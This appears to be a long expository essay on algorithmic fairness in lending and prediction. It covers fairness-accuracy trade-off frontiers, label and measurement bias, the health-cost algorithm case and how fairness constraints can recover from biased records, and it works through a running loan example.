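|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 45 | 37.5 |
| Low scores merged | 45 | 21.4 |
| High scores merged | 35 | 34.3 |

The full scores are at least as good as the others in both columns. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, explains why this holds in general. If people act on scores in the best way for their own aims, more informative scores cannot leave them worse off, whatever those aims are.

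Merging the low scores wouldn't affect a lender that cares only about profit, because it doesn't lend to people with low scores anyway. But a lender that wants 60 approvals in each group would make its 30 extra loans to people with an average repayment probability of 0.64. Those loans would lose the lender a lot of money and, based on the figures from Liu and colleagues, slightly harm the average borrower.

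But if the full scores aren't available, the profit-maximising lender prefers the model with the low scores merged, and the lender that wants equal approvals prefers the one with the high scores merged. Neither model contains all the information in the other, so a preference for fairness does change the choice of prediction function. The irrelevance result is reliable only when one candidate model is better informed than the others everywhere, and I see no reason to expect that of real models, which are all imperfect.

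There is still a good argument against building preferences into training. A developer could make each default count four times as much as each repayment, to reflect the lender's costs. With perfect training, this would not change who is approved. An applicant with a 0.8 probability of repaying would get a weighted score of 0.8 / (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.5 on the weighted scores would approve the same people as a cutoff of 0.8 on the unweighted ones. But real training also penalises extreme scores, to stop the model from fitting noise. Gans explains that this penalty, combined with the weights, can push scores so close together that no cutoff can separate people the lender would want to treat differently. Unweighted probabilities preserve the distinction, and the lender can move its cutoffs later if its costs or its views on fairness change.

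Similar risks apply to group weights, which *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) puts directly into the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. However, Gans's proof requires that weighting make extra information less valuable to the training process. He shows that some common ways of scaling the weights can violate this condition, and weighted training could then produce more informative scores than unweighted training.

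### When the records are wrong

The 2018 argument takes for granted that the recorded outcome is the one the planner cares about. In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), the authors separate this problem from others by splitting the difference between two groups' average predictions into three parts:

$$\underbrace{E[Y^*|A]-E[Y^*|B]}_{\text{base rates}} + \underbrace{E[\Delta|A]-E[\Delta|B]}_{\text{measurement error}} + \underbrace{\hat\varepsilon_A-\hat\varepsilon_B}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

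Here $Y^*$ is the true outcome, $\Delta$ is the recorded outcome minus the true one, and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the gap between the model's average prediction for a group and the group's average recorded outcome.

The average score in the lending example is 0.79 in group A and 0.72 in group B, and the whole 7-point difference comes from base rates. If the lender's records wrongly showed one in ten of group B's repaid loans as defaults, B's average score would fall to 0.648 and the difference would grow to 14.2 points, of which 7.2 would be measurement error. Better records would remove those 7.2 points, but the other 7 reflect the applicants' circumstances, and Rambachan and colleagues argue that reducing such a difference may take policies that reach people long before they apply for a loan.

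Estimation error often arises because the training data contain few members of a group. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara et al., 2023) used a national survey of US students that began in 2002 and found that models of college success were less accurate for racially minoritised students. The usual corrections for bias mostly failed to help. The formula can miss this problem because it only compares averages. Both merged models above give group B the correct average score of 0.72, so they have no estimation error by this measure, but they rank people worse.

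Measurement error alone doesn't refute the irrelevance claim. A lender that knows one in ten of group B's repayments is missing from the records can lower that group's cutoff from 0.8 to 0.72 and approve the right people. Rambachan and colleagues prove this for large datasets. The planner should predict the recorded outcome as accurately as possible, then adjust the predictions using her beliefs about the errors. She should ignore the data only if she thinks the records carry no information about the true outcome, so an employer with only biased performance reviews should still use them.

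The hard part is knowing what the errors are. Suppose the records omit one in five repayments by group B's strongest applicants and none by anyone else. Those applicants would score 0.72, below the applicants at 0.75, and no cutoff for group B could fix that order. The lender would have to correct particular people's scores, using beliefs that its own data can't confirm. I think the separation between prediction and preference is then mostly formal, because the lender's views on fairness could easily influence which corrections it believes.

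Past discrimination can distort predictions in either direction. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) warns that a model trained to predict past decisions, such as whom a manager hired, may learn the manager's bias. It proposes predicting the decision each person deserved instead, which requires an extra variable that provides information about what people deserved but doesn't influence how the unfairness worked.

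Predicting outcomes can have the opposite effect. If judges release Black defendants only when they are especially low-risk, those they release will have good records of coming to court. Rambachan and colleagues point out that a model trained on those records will then rate Black defendants favourably.

### When the cutoffs have to match

Some planners can't set different cutoffs for different groups, often for legal reasons. They then have only one cutoff to adjust, and the most accurate scores may no longer be the best ones for their goals.

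With the full scores, a common cutoff of 0.75 earns the lender 30 and leaves a gap of 10 points. With the high scores merged and a common cutoff of 0.8, the lender approves 60 in A and 70 in B. The gap is again 10 points, this time in B's favour, and the lender earns 35. A lender that wants a small gap does better with the worse scores, because it can't tell which of group B's applicants are below break-even. Both options are worse than using separate cutoffs on the full scores, which earns 37.5 with no gap. So the claim still holds about the cost of banning separate cutoffs, but the lender can no longer use it to choose a model.

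The form of the preference also affects whether the best rule approves the best applicants in each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that if the planner wants approved borrowers to repay at the same rate in each group, the best rule can set a maximum score for one group, turning away its best applicants. Accurate scores are still useful for finding that rule.

Prediction errors can also prevent a lender from achieving a fairness goal that depends on outcomes. A lender can equalise overall approval rates even if its scores are wrong. But if it equalises approval rates among the people it predicts will repay, the rates may still differ among those who actually repay. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) investigates this problem and describes a rival method by Wang and Chen, which trains predictions jointly for accuracy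 and for the fairness of the resulting decisions. Their method requires retraining, and the developer has to know the fairness goal beforehand.

### When one party predicts and another decides

The planner in the theory controls both the scores and the cutoffs. In practice, a bank may buy its scores from a software company or get them from a separate data science department. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, think this makes it more important to keep the two stages separate. They hold that only the whole decision system can be fair or unfair, because a prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it.

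The modeller also lacks the information to make the decisions fair. The right cutoff depends partly on what else the bank could do with the money. In the example, an alternative use worth 0.25 per loan would raise the bank's cutoff from 0.8 to 0.85. A software company that builds the model doesn't know that figure, and a model that leads to fair decisions at one cutoff may not at another. Scantamburlo and colleagues propose that the bank choose the fairness measure and how far to enforce it, while the modeller supplies sound predictions and the information the bank needs for those choices.

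This works if the bank wants to be fair. A bank that does not care about fairness can use better scores to pursue its own goals. Rambachan and colleagues find that a regulator may then want to restrict the inputs unless firms fully disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule.

Gans's result also assumes that well-meaning users can work out and apply the right cutoff without effort. If busy loan officers can't, he finds that it may be better to build the preferences into the model and give them something simpler to follow.

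### Whether a prediction can be neutral

A common reply to the economists is that a prediction function already reflects its designers' choices about what to predict, which data to use and which errors to penalise. Any of these choices can favour one group.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues accept most of this. They see the danger of discrimination in the choice of outcome, inputs and training procedure, and they want firms to keep records of all three. One of their examples is a university with a climate hostile to women, whose data would understate how well women can do elsewhere. In a well-known case, a health algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs. The irrelevance result takes these choices as given, so it can't show that fairness is irrelevant to them.

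An economist could answer that designers should pick the target that best matches what the planner values. That is easy for a lender, which wants its money back, but "success at college" is much harder to define. In the admissions data, the difference in success rates between white and Black students is 12.7 percentage points if success means a grade average of at least 2.75, 16.5 points if it means graduating by 2000, and 17.3 points if it means an average of at least 3.25. The choice of target can therefore change the base-rate difference by up to 4.6 points before anyone fits a model.

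The choice of loss function is not entirely neutral either. Gans notes that many loss functions are minimized, on average, by predicting the true probabilities, but that they can lead to different predictions when learning is limited. With one, a model might learn to separate group B's applicants with a probability of 0.9 from those at 0.75, and with another, those at 0.75 from those at 0.5.

The same goes for spending on data. If a lender's model merges group B's low scores, data that told those applicants apart would add nothing to its profit, so a lender that wants only profit has no reason to buy it. A lender that wants 60 approvals in each group would gain 16 from the same data. Fairness can therefore affect predictions before anyone compares models, by determining which data is worth buying.

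## The case for treating fairness as a separate objective

A fixed limit and a stated preference both require the lender to decide how much fairness it wants before it has seen what fairness costs. It has to name a maximum gap, or a value for each extra loan in group B, perhaps without knowing that closing the whole gap would cost 7.5 in profit. People who treat fairness as a separate objective first measure every candidate model's fairness as well as its accuracy or profit, and discard the dominated models. Someone then chooses after seeing how the remaining models compare.

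Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, object that building a fairness limit or penalty into training restricts what decision-makers can see. Setting a limit well requires knowing beforehand how large a gap to expect, which varies between fairness measures and datasets. Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, propose training a set of models, from the most accurate to the fairest, and letting someone such as a regulator choose one. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, call fairness "a negotiated trade-off" and want everyone with a stake in the decision to see the options before debating them.

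### Four ways to find the frontier

The lending example has few enough options to list by hand. A neural network has far too many possible settings for that, so developers need a way to search for the undominated ones.

The simplest is a weighted sum. If $L(\theta)$ is the prediction loss of a model with settings $\theta$, and $F(\theta)$ is its unfairness, such as its gap, the developer trains the model to minimise

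$$(1-\lambda)\,L(\theta) + \lambda\,F(\theta)$$

The weight $\lambda$ on fairness ranges from 0, where fairness is ignored, to 1, where only fairness counts. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) varies $\lambda$ across this range so that both the decision-maker and the people affected can see how much loss comes with each gain in fairness.

A sequence of constraints involves training a series of models, starting with a loose limit on the gap between groups and tightening it with each model until it reaches zero.

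Chebyshev scalarisation also uses weights but combines the objectives differently. The developer rescales both objectives so that 0 is the best value found and 1 is the worst, then trains the model to minimise

$$\max\{(1-\lambda)\,\tilde L(\theta),\; \lambda\,\tilde F(\theta)\}$$

where the tildes mark the rescaled versions. Only the larger of the two terms counts, so an excellent result on one objective can't make up for a terrible one on the other.

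Multi-gradient descent needs no weights on the objectives. Ordinary training repeatedly changes a model's settings in the direction that reduces a single loss fastest. Multi-gradient descent uses a direction that improves all the objectives at once, and stops when no such direction is left. For example, a lender with the common cutoff at 0.75 could refuse ten of the people in group A who score 0.75, which would raise its profit from 30 to 32.5 and close its 10-point gap.

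Liu and Vicente start from five random models and run this procedure several times from each. Each run uses random batches of data, so the runs end at different models. They discard the dominated models and repeat the process from the rest until they have about 1,500 models or reach a step limit.

### Where weights and limits part ways

These methods can select different models, and the lending example is a clean case. Each point of gap on its frontier adds 0.25 to profit, so the profit at a gap of $g$ points is $37.5 + 0.25g$. A lender that charges itself $w$ for each point of gap therefore maximises

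$$37.5 + (0.25 - w)\,g$$

If $w$ is below 0.25, the total rises with the gap, so the lender keeps the full 30-point gap. If $w$ is above 0.25, the lender closes the gap completely. At exactly 0.25, every gap from 0 to 30 points gives the same total, so the weight doesn't determine which one the lender chooses.

| Method | Setting | Gap selected | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.20 per point | 30 | 45 |
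| Weighted sum | 0.25 per point | Any from 0 to 30 | 37.5 to 45 |
| Weighted sum | 0.30 per point | 0 | 37.5 |
| Constraint | At most 20 points | 20 | 42.5 |
| Constraint | At most 10 points | 10 | 40 |
| Chebyshev | Weight of 1/3 on fairness | 20 | 42.5 |
| Chebyshev | Weight of 2/3 on fairness | 10 | 40 |

A lender that wants a gap of 10 can't get it by adjusting the price per point, but can by setting a limit on the gap or using a Chebyshev weight, which produces a gap of $30(1-\lambda)$ on this frontier.

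With a smoother range of scores, the frontier curves. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) sets out the standard result for convex problems, where the frontier never bends inward. In these problems, every limit on the gap has a matching weight, equal to the rate at which the main objective improves as the limit loosens. But someone still has to find that weight. In one of the paper's examples, a neural network had to use no more than half of its parameters. Finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs, while a method that worked with the limit directly could meet the requirement in one.

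They illustrate this with a weighted sum whose weight changes during training. The weight rises while the model violates the limit and falls once the model is comfortably within it.

Some frontiers curve inward, and then there may be no weight that selects the same model as a limit on the gap. Suppose the lender must choose among three ready-made models with profits of 45, 40 and 37.5 and gaps of 30, 15 and 0. None dominates another. In a weighted sum, the middle model beats the first only if the weight on each point of gap is above 0.33, and beats the third only if it is below 0.17, so no weight selects the middle model. A limit of 15 points selects it, and so does Chebyshev scalarisation with equal weights.

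Wei and Niethammer chose the Chebyshev method because a neural network's frontier may well be non-convex. A constraint can select models that no choice of weights can, so they go too far in describing most methods that build fairness into training, including Zafar and colleagues' constraint, as weighted sums in another form.

The practical loss from using weights is smaller than it seems. If the lender used the first model for a random half of its applicants and the third for the rest, it would expect a profit of 41.25 at a gap of 15, which is better than the middle model. Gupta and colleagues prove that randomising between models fills in every sag in the trade-off curve, so weighted sums miss only models that some lottery would match or beat. A lender that can't or won't decide by lottery still needs one of the other methods.

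Evenly spaced Chebyshev weights tend to produce clumps of similar models, so Wei and Niethammer spaced theirs roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The Chebyshev method can also return a dominated model, meaning that another model equals it on one objective and beats it on the other. They therefore trained 1,500 networks for each problem, using 15 weights on each of 100 random splits of the data, and discarded the dominated ones. Each network took about half an hour to train.

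### Stating priorities before or after the search

Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, separates two questions that are easy to run together. One is when the decision-maker states priorities, which can be before the search for models or after it. The other is whether priorities steer the search. Champion calls a search biased if it aims at a particular balance between the objectives, and unbiased if it doesn't. (Neither term has anything to do with prejudice.)

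| | Priorities stated before | Priorities stated after |
|---|---|---|
| Biased search | One weight or one limit gives one model | A person chooses from the results of a sweep of weights or limits |
| Unbiased search | Multi-gradient descent, then an automatic choice by preset priorities | Multi-gradient descent, then a person chooses |

Under this scheme, a lender can use constraints and still treat fairness as a separate objective. It does so if it trains models under limits of 30, 20, 10 and 0 points and compares the results. The right-hand column shows what distinguishes this view.

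Champion argues that biased and unbiased searches both reliably find undominated models, so the choice between them has to depend on other considerations. The main experimental evidence comes from Liu and Vicente, who compared multi-gradient descent with training under Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint at a range of limits. They trained simple linear models on census records of 45,222 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. The multi-gradient models dominated the constrained ones in some parts of the frontier when they measured fairness by gender, but the constrained models dominated in some parts when they measured it by race. Over 40 test problems, the constraint sweep did slightly better on dominance, while multi-gradient descent covered the frontier more evenly and used less computing time.

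Half of the 40 problems used synthetic data and the other half all came from the same census records, so they are less varied than one might expect from 40 problems. All 40 were also convex. Liu and Vicente then tried equal opportunity, which makes the problem non-convex, on the Broward County records, and the constraint sweep produced no reasonable trade-offs. Champion acknowledges this in a footnote and allows that the type of problem may matter. The claim that the two kinds of search are equally good is therefore well supported for simple models with convex measures, but not for neural networks.

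In the same experiment, Liu and Vicente found that 70–80% of the models from the constraint sweep were dominated, and removed them before making the comparison. Anyone who runs a sweep can do the same, but a lender that sets one limit and trains one model has nothing to compare it with, and could easily deploy a dominated model without knowing. Although the margins may have been tiny, this is a good reason to train more than one model.

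Champion gives three considerations for choosing between a biased and an unbiased search. The first is efficiency, which favors a biased search if the lender wants a single model and an unbiased one if it wants the whole frontier. An unbiased search also gives finer control, because it is hard to know in advance which weights or limits will produce well-spaced models. Finally, an unbiased search adapts more easily to new data. Liu and Vicente, for example, added the census records 2,000 at a time and updated the existing frontier instead of starting again.

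Champion thinks that a decision-maker with clear requirements has good reason to state them before looking at the frontier. One who is unsure can look at the frontier for a "knee", a point beyond which a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on the other. The lending example has no knee, because the trade-off is constant along its frontier. Even when a frontier has a knee, a lender that picks it by default hasn't made a judgement about fairness.

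### Changing the balance after training

A lender that has chosen a point on the frontier may later want to move, perhaps because a regulator has tightened its guidelines. If the balance was fixed during training, the lender has to retrain the model. Some researchers have therefore developed models whose balance can be adjusted after training. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) describes a method that trains one model to cover a range of settings, from the most accurate to the fairest. The user picks a setting when using the model.

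Another method, YOTO, gives the model the desired balance between fairness and accuracy as an extra input. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) point out that such a model may need a network about twice as wide to perform as well as separately trained ones. They prefer to adjust group-specific cutoffs after training. To make this work better, their training method moves the model's representations of people's data closer to the boundary that the fairest version would use. When the lender relaxes its fairness limit and the cutoffs move away from that boundary, more decisions change and accuracy recovers faster.

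In their experiments, this method did about as well as retraining for every new balance, and better than adjusting the cutoffs of an ordinary model. The second result seems to conflict with *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, which found that no other method beat applying a separate cutoff for each group to the most accurate model.

A company that can make a model's fairness setting stricter overnight to satisfy a regulator can relax it just as quickly. *You Only Debias Once* even considers using different settings for different people, on the grounds that the stakes vary between them. An adjustable model needs a record of who changed the setting, when and why.

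### Measuring fairness by what happens to people

Gupta and colleagues change the quantities on the axes. They distinguish three parties: the decision-maker, the people it decides about, and a social planner, such as a regulator, who cares about how the benefits are distributed across groups. Each party has a utility, a number measuring how good the results are from its point of view.

In their lending case, the bank's utility is its expected profit. An applicant's utility is 10 for a loan they repay and −5 for one they default on. Being refused is worth −1 to someone who would have repaid and 0 to someone who would have defaulted. The planner averages the applicants' utilities within each group. An Egalitarian planner minimizes the difference between the averages, and a Rawlsian planner maximizes the lower average.

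The table applies their numbers for applicants to the running example.

| Decision rule | Profit | Average utility in A | Average utility in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff at 0.8 | 45 | 4.85 | 2.10 |
| 30 more approvals in B | 37.5 | 4.85 | 4.20 |
| 39 more approvals in B | 35.25 | 4.85 | 4.83 |
| 30 fewer approvals in A | 30 | 2.03 | 2.10 |
| Approve everyone | −45 | 6.85 | 5.80 |

Equal approval rates still leave group A ahead by 0.65, mostly because more of its borrowers repay. Closing that gap takes nine more loans in group B. The Egalitarian planner would rate the fourth row almost as highly, even though 30 good applicants in group A lose their loans. The Rawlsian planner would reject that row because the lower average falls below its starting value.

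Gupta and colleagues ran their lending case on 1,000 German credit applications, comparing men and women. They found the models that couldn't be improved on accuracy or equal opportunity without getting worse on the other, then calculated each model's profit and planner's utility. These models covered only a small part of the frontier for profit and planner's utility, and many fell short of it. With separate cutoffs for men and women, the bank could keep about 98% of its maximum utility under the Rawlsian measure. Removing all unfairness under the Egalitarian measure left it with less than 75%. They conclude that imposing a fairness limit without first looking at the trade-offs can mislead.

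That conclusion is reasonable, but we can infer little about real banks from the percentages. The study sets the loss on a default at only 1% of the loan. A bank that loses so little will want to approve nearly everyone, which also helps the worst-off group. This probably explains most of the 98%. The network that produced the scores also correctly classified about 98% of the applications it trained on but only 72% of new ones, so its estimates of repayment are rough.

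They also tested lotteries, in which the chance of approval rises gradually with the score instead of jumping at a cutoff. Across five datasets, lotteries often improved the trade-off under the Egalitarian measure but made little difference under the Rawlsian one. In tests on synthetic credit data, lotteries did not help when the loss from a default was at least as large as the gain from a repaid loan, as in the running example.

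The approach is weakest in its numbers for applicants, which Gupta and colleagues admit people may dispute. With their numbers, someone with an even chance of repaying is better off with a loan, so the Rawlsian planner would have the lender approve everyone. Under Liu, Dean and colleagues' credit-score figures, the same loan harms the average borrower, and a planner using them would stop at 0.75.

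### What laying out the options achieves

The least controversial benefit of treating fairness as a separate objective is that it exposes dominated models, such as the common cutoff at 0.75. Champion suggests that lenders may even owe it to applicants to avoid such models, because a lender that accepts a needless loss of accuracy or fairness hasn't properly considered applicants' claims.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, make it easier to check for this. They prove that for a wide range of fairness measures, and at any level of fairness, the frontier consists of group-specific cutoffs on the probability of repayment, whatever technique produced the model. Finding it requires a good estimate of how those probabilities are distributed within each group, but not a perfect prediction for each person. A regulator could use this to estimate how far a lender's system falls short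 of the best possible one. An undominated model can still be unacceptable, because the frontier includes rules that treat people differently by group, which the law may forbid, and under some fairness measures it also includes rules that favor people who are less likely to repay.

Laying out the options also shows how much accuracy a fairer model gives up. On the census data, Liu and Vicente brought the difference between men's and women's rates close to zero while losing about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. An employer who has assumed that fairness would ruin its model, or a critic who has assumed that it would sacrifice nothing, can check that assumption against such a figure.

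The claim about responsibility is weaker. Someone who picks a model from a list showing each model's profit and gap can't later say that the algorithm left them no choice. But Ramirez and colleagues make nearly the opposite argument about weights. They argue that a developer can relax the fairness requirement by lowering its weight and pass the change off as routine tuning, whereas anyone can check whether a model meets a stated limit. This is true of weights hidden in training code, but it doesn't apply to a lender that chooses a model from the frontier and publishes its gap, because outsiders can hold the lender to that number as they would to a limit.

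### Objections and replies

Some people believe that equal treatment is a right and so should not be traded for accuracy or profit at a fixed rate. Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should train the model under a constraint when a requirement is non-negotiable, but they accept multi-objective methods for softer preferences.

Defenders of a separate objective can reply that measuring a trade-off doesn't commit anyone to making it. A lender can first rule out every model with a gap above 10 points and then compare the rest. It would see that reducing the gap from 10 points to zero costs 2.5, which a lender that only complied with the limit might never find out. Any limit above zero also tolerates some inequality, and choosing the limit without knowing the costs doesn't make it more principled.

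This reply works less well if the right in question is to receive the same decision as everyone else with the same score. The options that dominate the common cutoff at 0.75 all give loans to some people while refusing others with the same score, so someone who believes in this right will not consider the common cutoff dominated. Dominance depends on the listed objectives, and an unlisted right has no effect on the result. The remedy is to remove the options that violate the right before drawing the frontier.

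The same dependence makes the choice of fairness measure more important than the frontier suggests. Suppose the lender measures fairness by predictive parity, which the single cutoff at 0.8 already satisfies. That cutoff also earns the highest profit, so there is no trade-off between profit and fairness. The lender could present that result as proof that its model is fair, and the audience could not tell from it that the model's approval rates differ by 30 points between groups.

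The obvious reply is to include several fairness measures. Robertson and Schmid (2024), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, warn that optimising one notion of fairness can unintentionally violate others. Their method makes each measure a separate objective, and people decide which ones matter after seeing where they conflict. Sometimes the measures barely conflict. On the Broward County records, Liu and Vicente found that demographic parity and equal opportunity mostly improved together, with a small conflict at intermediate levels of accuracy.

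Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, go further and let stakeholders put weights on accuracy and eight fairness measures. The eight come from three choices: whether to compare individuals or groups, whether to accept existing differences in qualifications as legitimate, and whether to count everyone or only those who qualify. This makes the moral assumptions explicit, but again nobody can tell from a weight what gap it will produce.

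Adding measures also increases the number of undominated models, because a model that is worse on the existing measures may be better on a new one. Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space*, note that comparing dozens of models on several measures can overwhelm the people choosing. They group the models by which inputs drive their predictions, so that people can first choose among a few types. Hsiao, Roth and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, built an interactive tool for finding out what stakeholders prefer when competing definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied. Such tools help people handle the number of options, but someone still has to decide which measures to include.

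A lender that sets a limit of 10 points and a lender that picks the 10-point model from the frontier end up with the same decision rule, so a sceptic might ask what a separate objective adds. Wilms and Heitz's result supports the sceptic, because it implies that very different techniques will tend towards the same group-specific cutoffs if they work well. Defenders should concede the point. Their proposal concerns what people know when they choose and what they have to disclose afterwards, and a sequence of constraints serves that purpose well.

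The hardest objection to answer is that showing managers what fairness costs may lead them to favour profit. A manager who would have accepted a gap of zero as a company rule may reconsider after learning that it costs a sixth of the profit. The figures are also one-sided if they show what fairness costs the lender but not what applicants lose because of the gap.

Gupta and colleagues correct the second problem by putting applicants' welfare on the other axis. The manager would then see that the same 7.5 doubles the average utility of group B's applicants, from 2.10 to 4.20. On the first problem, defenders can point out that hiding the costs doesn't remove the pressure to maximise profit, since a lender that never measures fairness will usually deploy its most profitable model.

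But this reply assumes that fairness would otherwise not be measured at all. If the lender would otherwise have obeyed a firm limit, an open choice could leave applicants worse off. Gupta and colleagues expect the parties to choose together, with a social planner representing fairness, but most banks have nobody in that role. A lender choosing alone would decide how small the gap should be, even though reducing it lowers the lender's own profit.

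## The view that accuracy and profit are the wrong yardstick

The approaches described so far are ways to decide how much accuracy and profit a lender should give up for fairness. Some critics question whether accuracy and profit are the right standards. Some point out that developers check accuracy against a recorded outcome, such as an arrest or a medical bill, which may be a poor measure of what matters. Others object that profit is only the decision-maker's interest, and that most fairness measures are built around that interest.

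### Predicting cost instead of health

The best-documented case of a bad stand-in is a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, along with patients' health records. Outside researchers rarely get this much access.

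They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. At the top-3% cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. They then simulated a corrected system, replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

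The algorithm did not use race, and its predictions of each patient's medical costs for the year were about right for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach, even for insured patients, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce the care Black patients receive. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, even if it is given more data.

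A model's label is the recorded outcome it learns to predict, and this kind of error is called label bias. To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models the same way, again without race, and changed only the label.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
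| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The last model is the worst of the three at finding expensive patients but the best at finding sick ones, so switching to it reduces accuracy only if the hospital measures accuracy by cost. The switch also nearly doubles the Black share of the group, without any fairness constraint.

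Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, and 26.9% if those among them with the worst predicted health had been picked.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. Among patients with the same score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

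Cost was a natural choice of label because insurers already record it, while health has no single measure. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

### Whether the trade-off is a myth

*The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) generalises from cases like this one. An employer wants to know who will be a good employee, but no dataset records that, so developers may train a model to find applicants who resemble past hires. The model's accuracy then measures how well it spots that resemblance. If past managers favoured men, a constraint that lowers this accuracy could make the model better at finding good employees.

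Cofone's main example is criminal justice, where courts want to know who will commit another crime but models predict who will be arrested again. The studies Cofone cites find that police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones, although some put the gap at 9% to 22% and others at more than double. Releasing more Black defendants than an arrest model recommends might therefore correct for an error in the arrest records.

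If so, the estimated rise in violent crime under fairness limits in Broward County may be too high, because it was based on arrests. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) argue that fairness interventions sometimes don't have the drawbacks that policy debates presume. But nobody has a full record of the crimes that police missed. Cofone acknowledges that an adjustment could correct too much or too little, and estimates of arrest bias vary so widely that a court would struggle to tell which.

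Cofone accepts that a real trade-off can exist, but only if the fairness measure does not already include accuracy, the recorded outcome closely tracks the one that matters, and the record is not biased. Skin cancer detection could meet all three conditions. A biopsy settles whether a lesion is malignant, and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. A model required to flag equal shares of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients would cause needless biopsies or miss cancers.

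The second and third conditions are sensible, but the first is a mistake. Cofone reasons that equalized odds and predictive parity can't conflict with accuracy because they compare a model's accuracy across groups. But equalized odds requires error rates to be equal, not low, which is why it cost the lender in Hardt and colleagues' credit data a fifth of its profit.

Cofone also considers real trade-offs uncommon. Lending may be a large exception, since Cofone grants that equalising approval rates can increase defaults if financial data predict repayment well. The lender in the running example is in this position.

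### How a fairness constraint can improve accuracy

The claim that a constraint can correct bad records has a mathematical basis. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies a model trained on records that are right for group A but too pessimistic about group B.

The running example doesn't meet their conditions, so take a different lender with records on 300 past borrowers from group A and 100 from group B. Half of each group had strong applications, and 80% of those borrowers repaid, compared with 20% of the rest. The most accurate rule is to approve the strong half of each group. Now suppose the records wrongly list half of group B's repayments as defaults. Of B's 50 strong applicants, 40 repaid, but the records list only 20 as having repaid, so a model trained to match the records will reject everyone in group B.

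Equal opportunity prevents this. A model that rejects all of B's recorded repayers would have to reject all of A's as well, which would cause many errors in the bigger group. A model that approves the strong half of each group meets the constraint even on the bad records, because it approves 80% of the recorded repayers in each.

| Training method | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth |
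|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 78.75% | 72.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 76.25% | 80% |

A developer who checked both models against the records would conclude that fairness costs 2.5 points of accuracy. In fact it gains 7.5.

Let $r$ be group B's share of the population, $\eta$ the error rate of the best rule, and $\nu$ the share of B's good outcomes that the records show as bad. For this kind of bias, Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

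$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big((1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\big) > 0$$

In the example, the left side of the inequality is 0.4. If B is no more than a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the inequality holds as long as the records get at least some of B's good outcomes right.

The theorem's other assumptions are more demanding. The two groups must have equal base rates, and the best rule must be equally accurate for both. Errors in the records must be unrelated to how strong an applicant looks, and data must be plentiful. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They think the assumption suits certain crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Cofone's example is close to this case.

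The choice of constraint matters too. Equalized odds would exclude the best rule in the example, because that rule approves 20% of A's recorded defaulters and 40% of B's. Demographic parity can fail when the records leave out some of B's repayers altogether, because the best rule then approves a smaller share of the people from B who remain in the data.

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) extend the result to many other kinds of data and find conditions under which demographic parity works. Their most general version still requires the best rule on the true data to be fair already. The lender in the running example has perfect records, and its most profitable rule violates equal opportunity, so the constraint would move it away from that rule.

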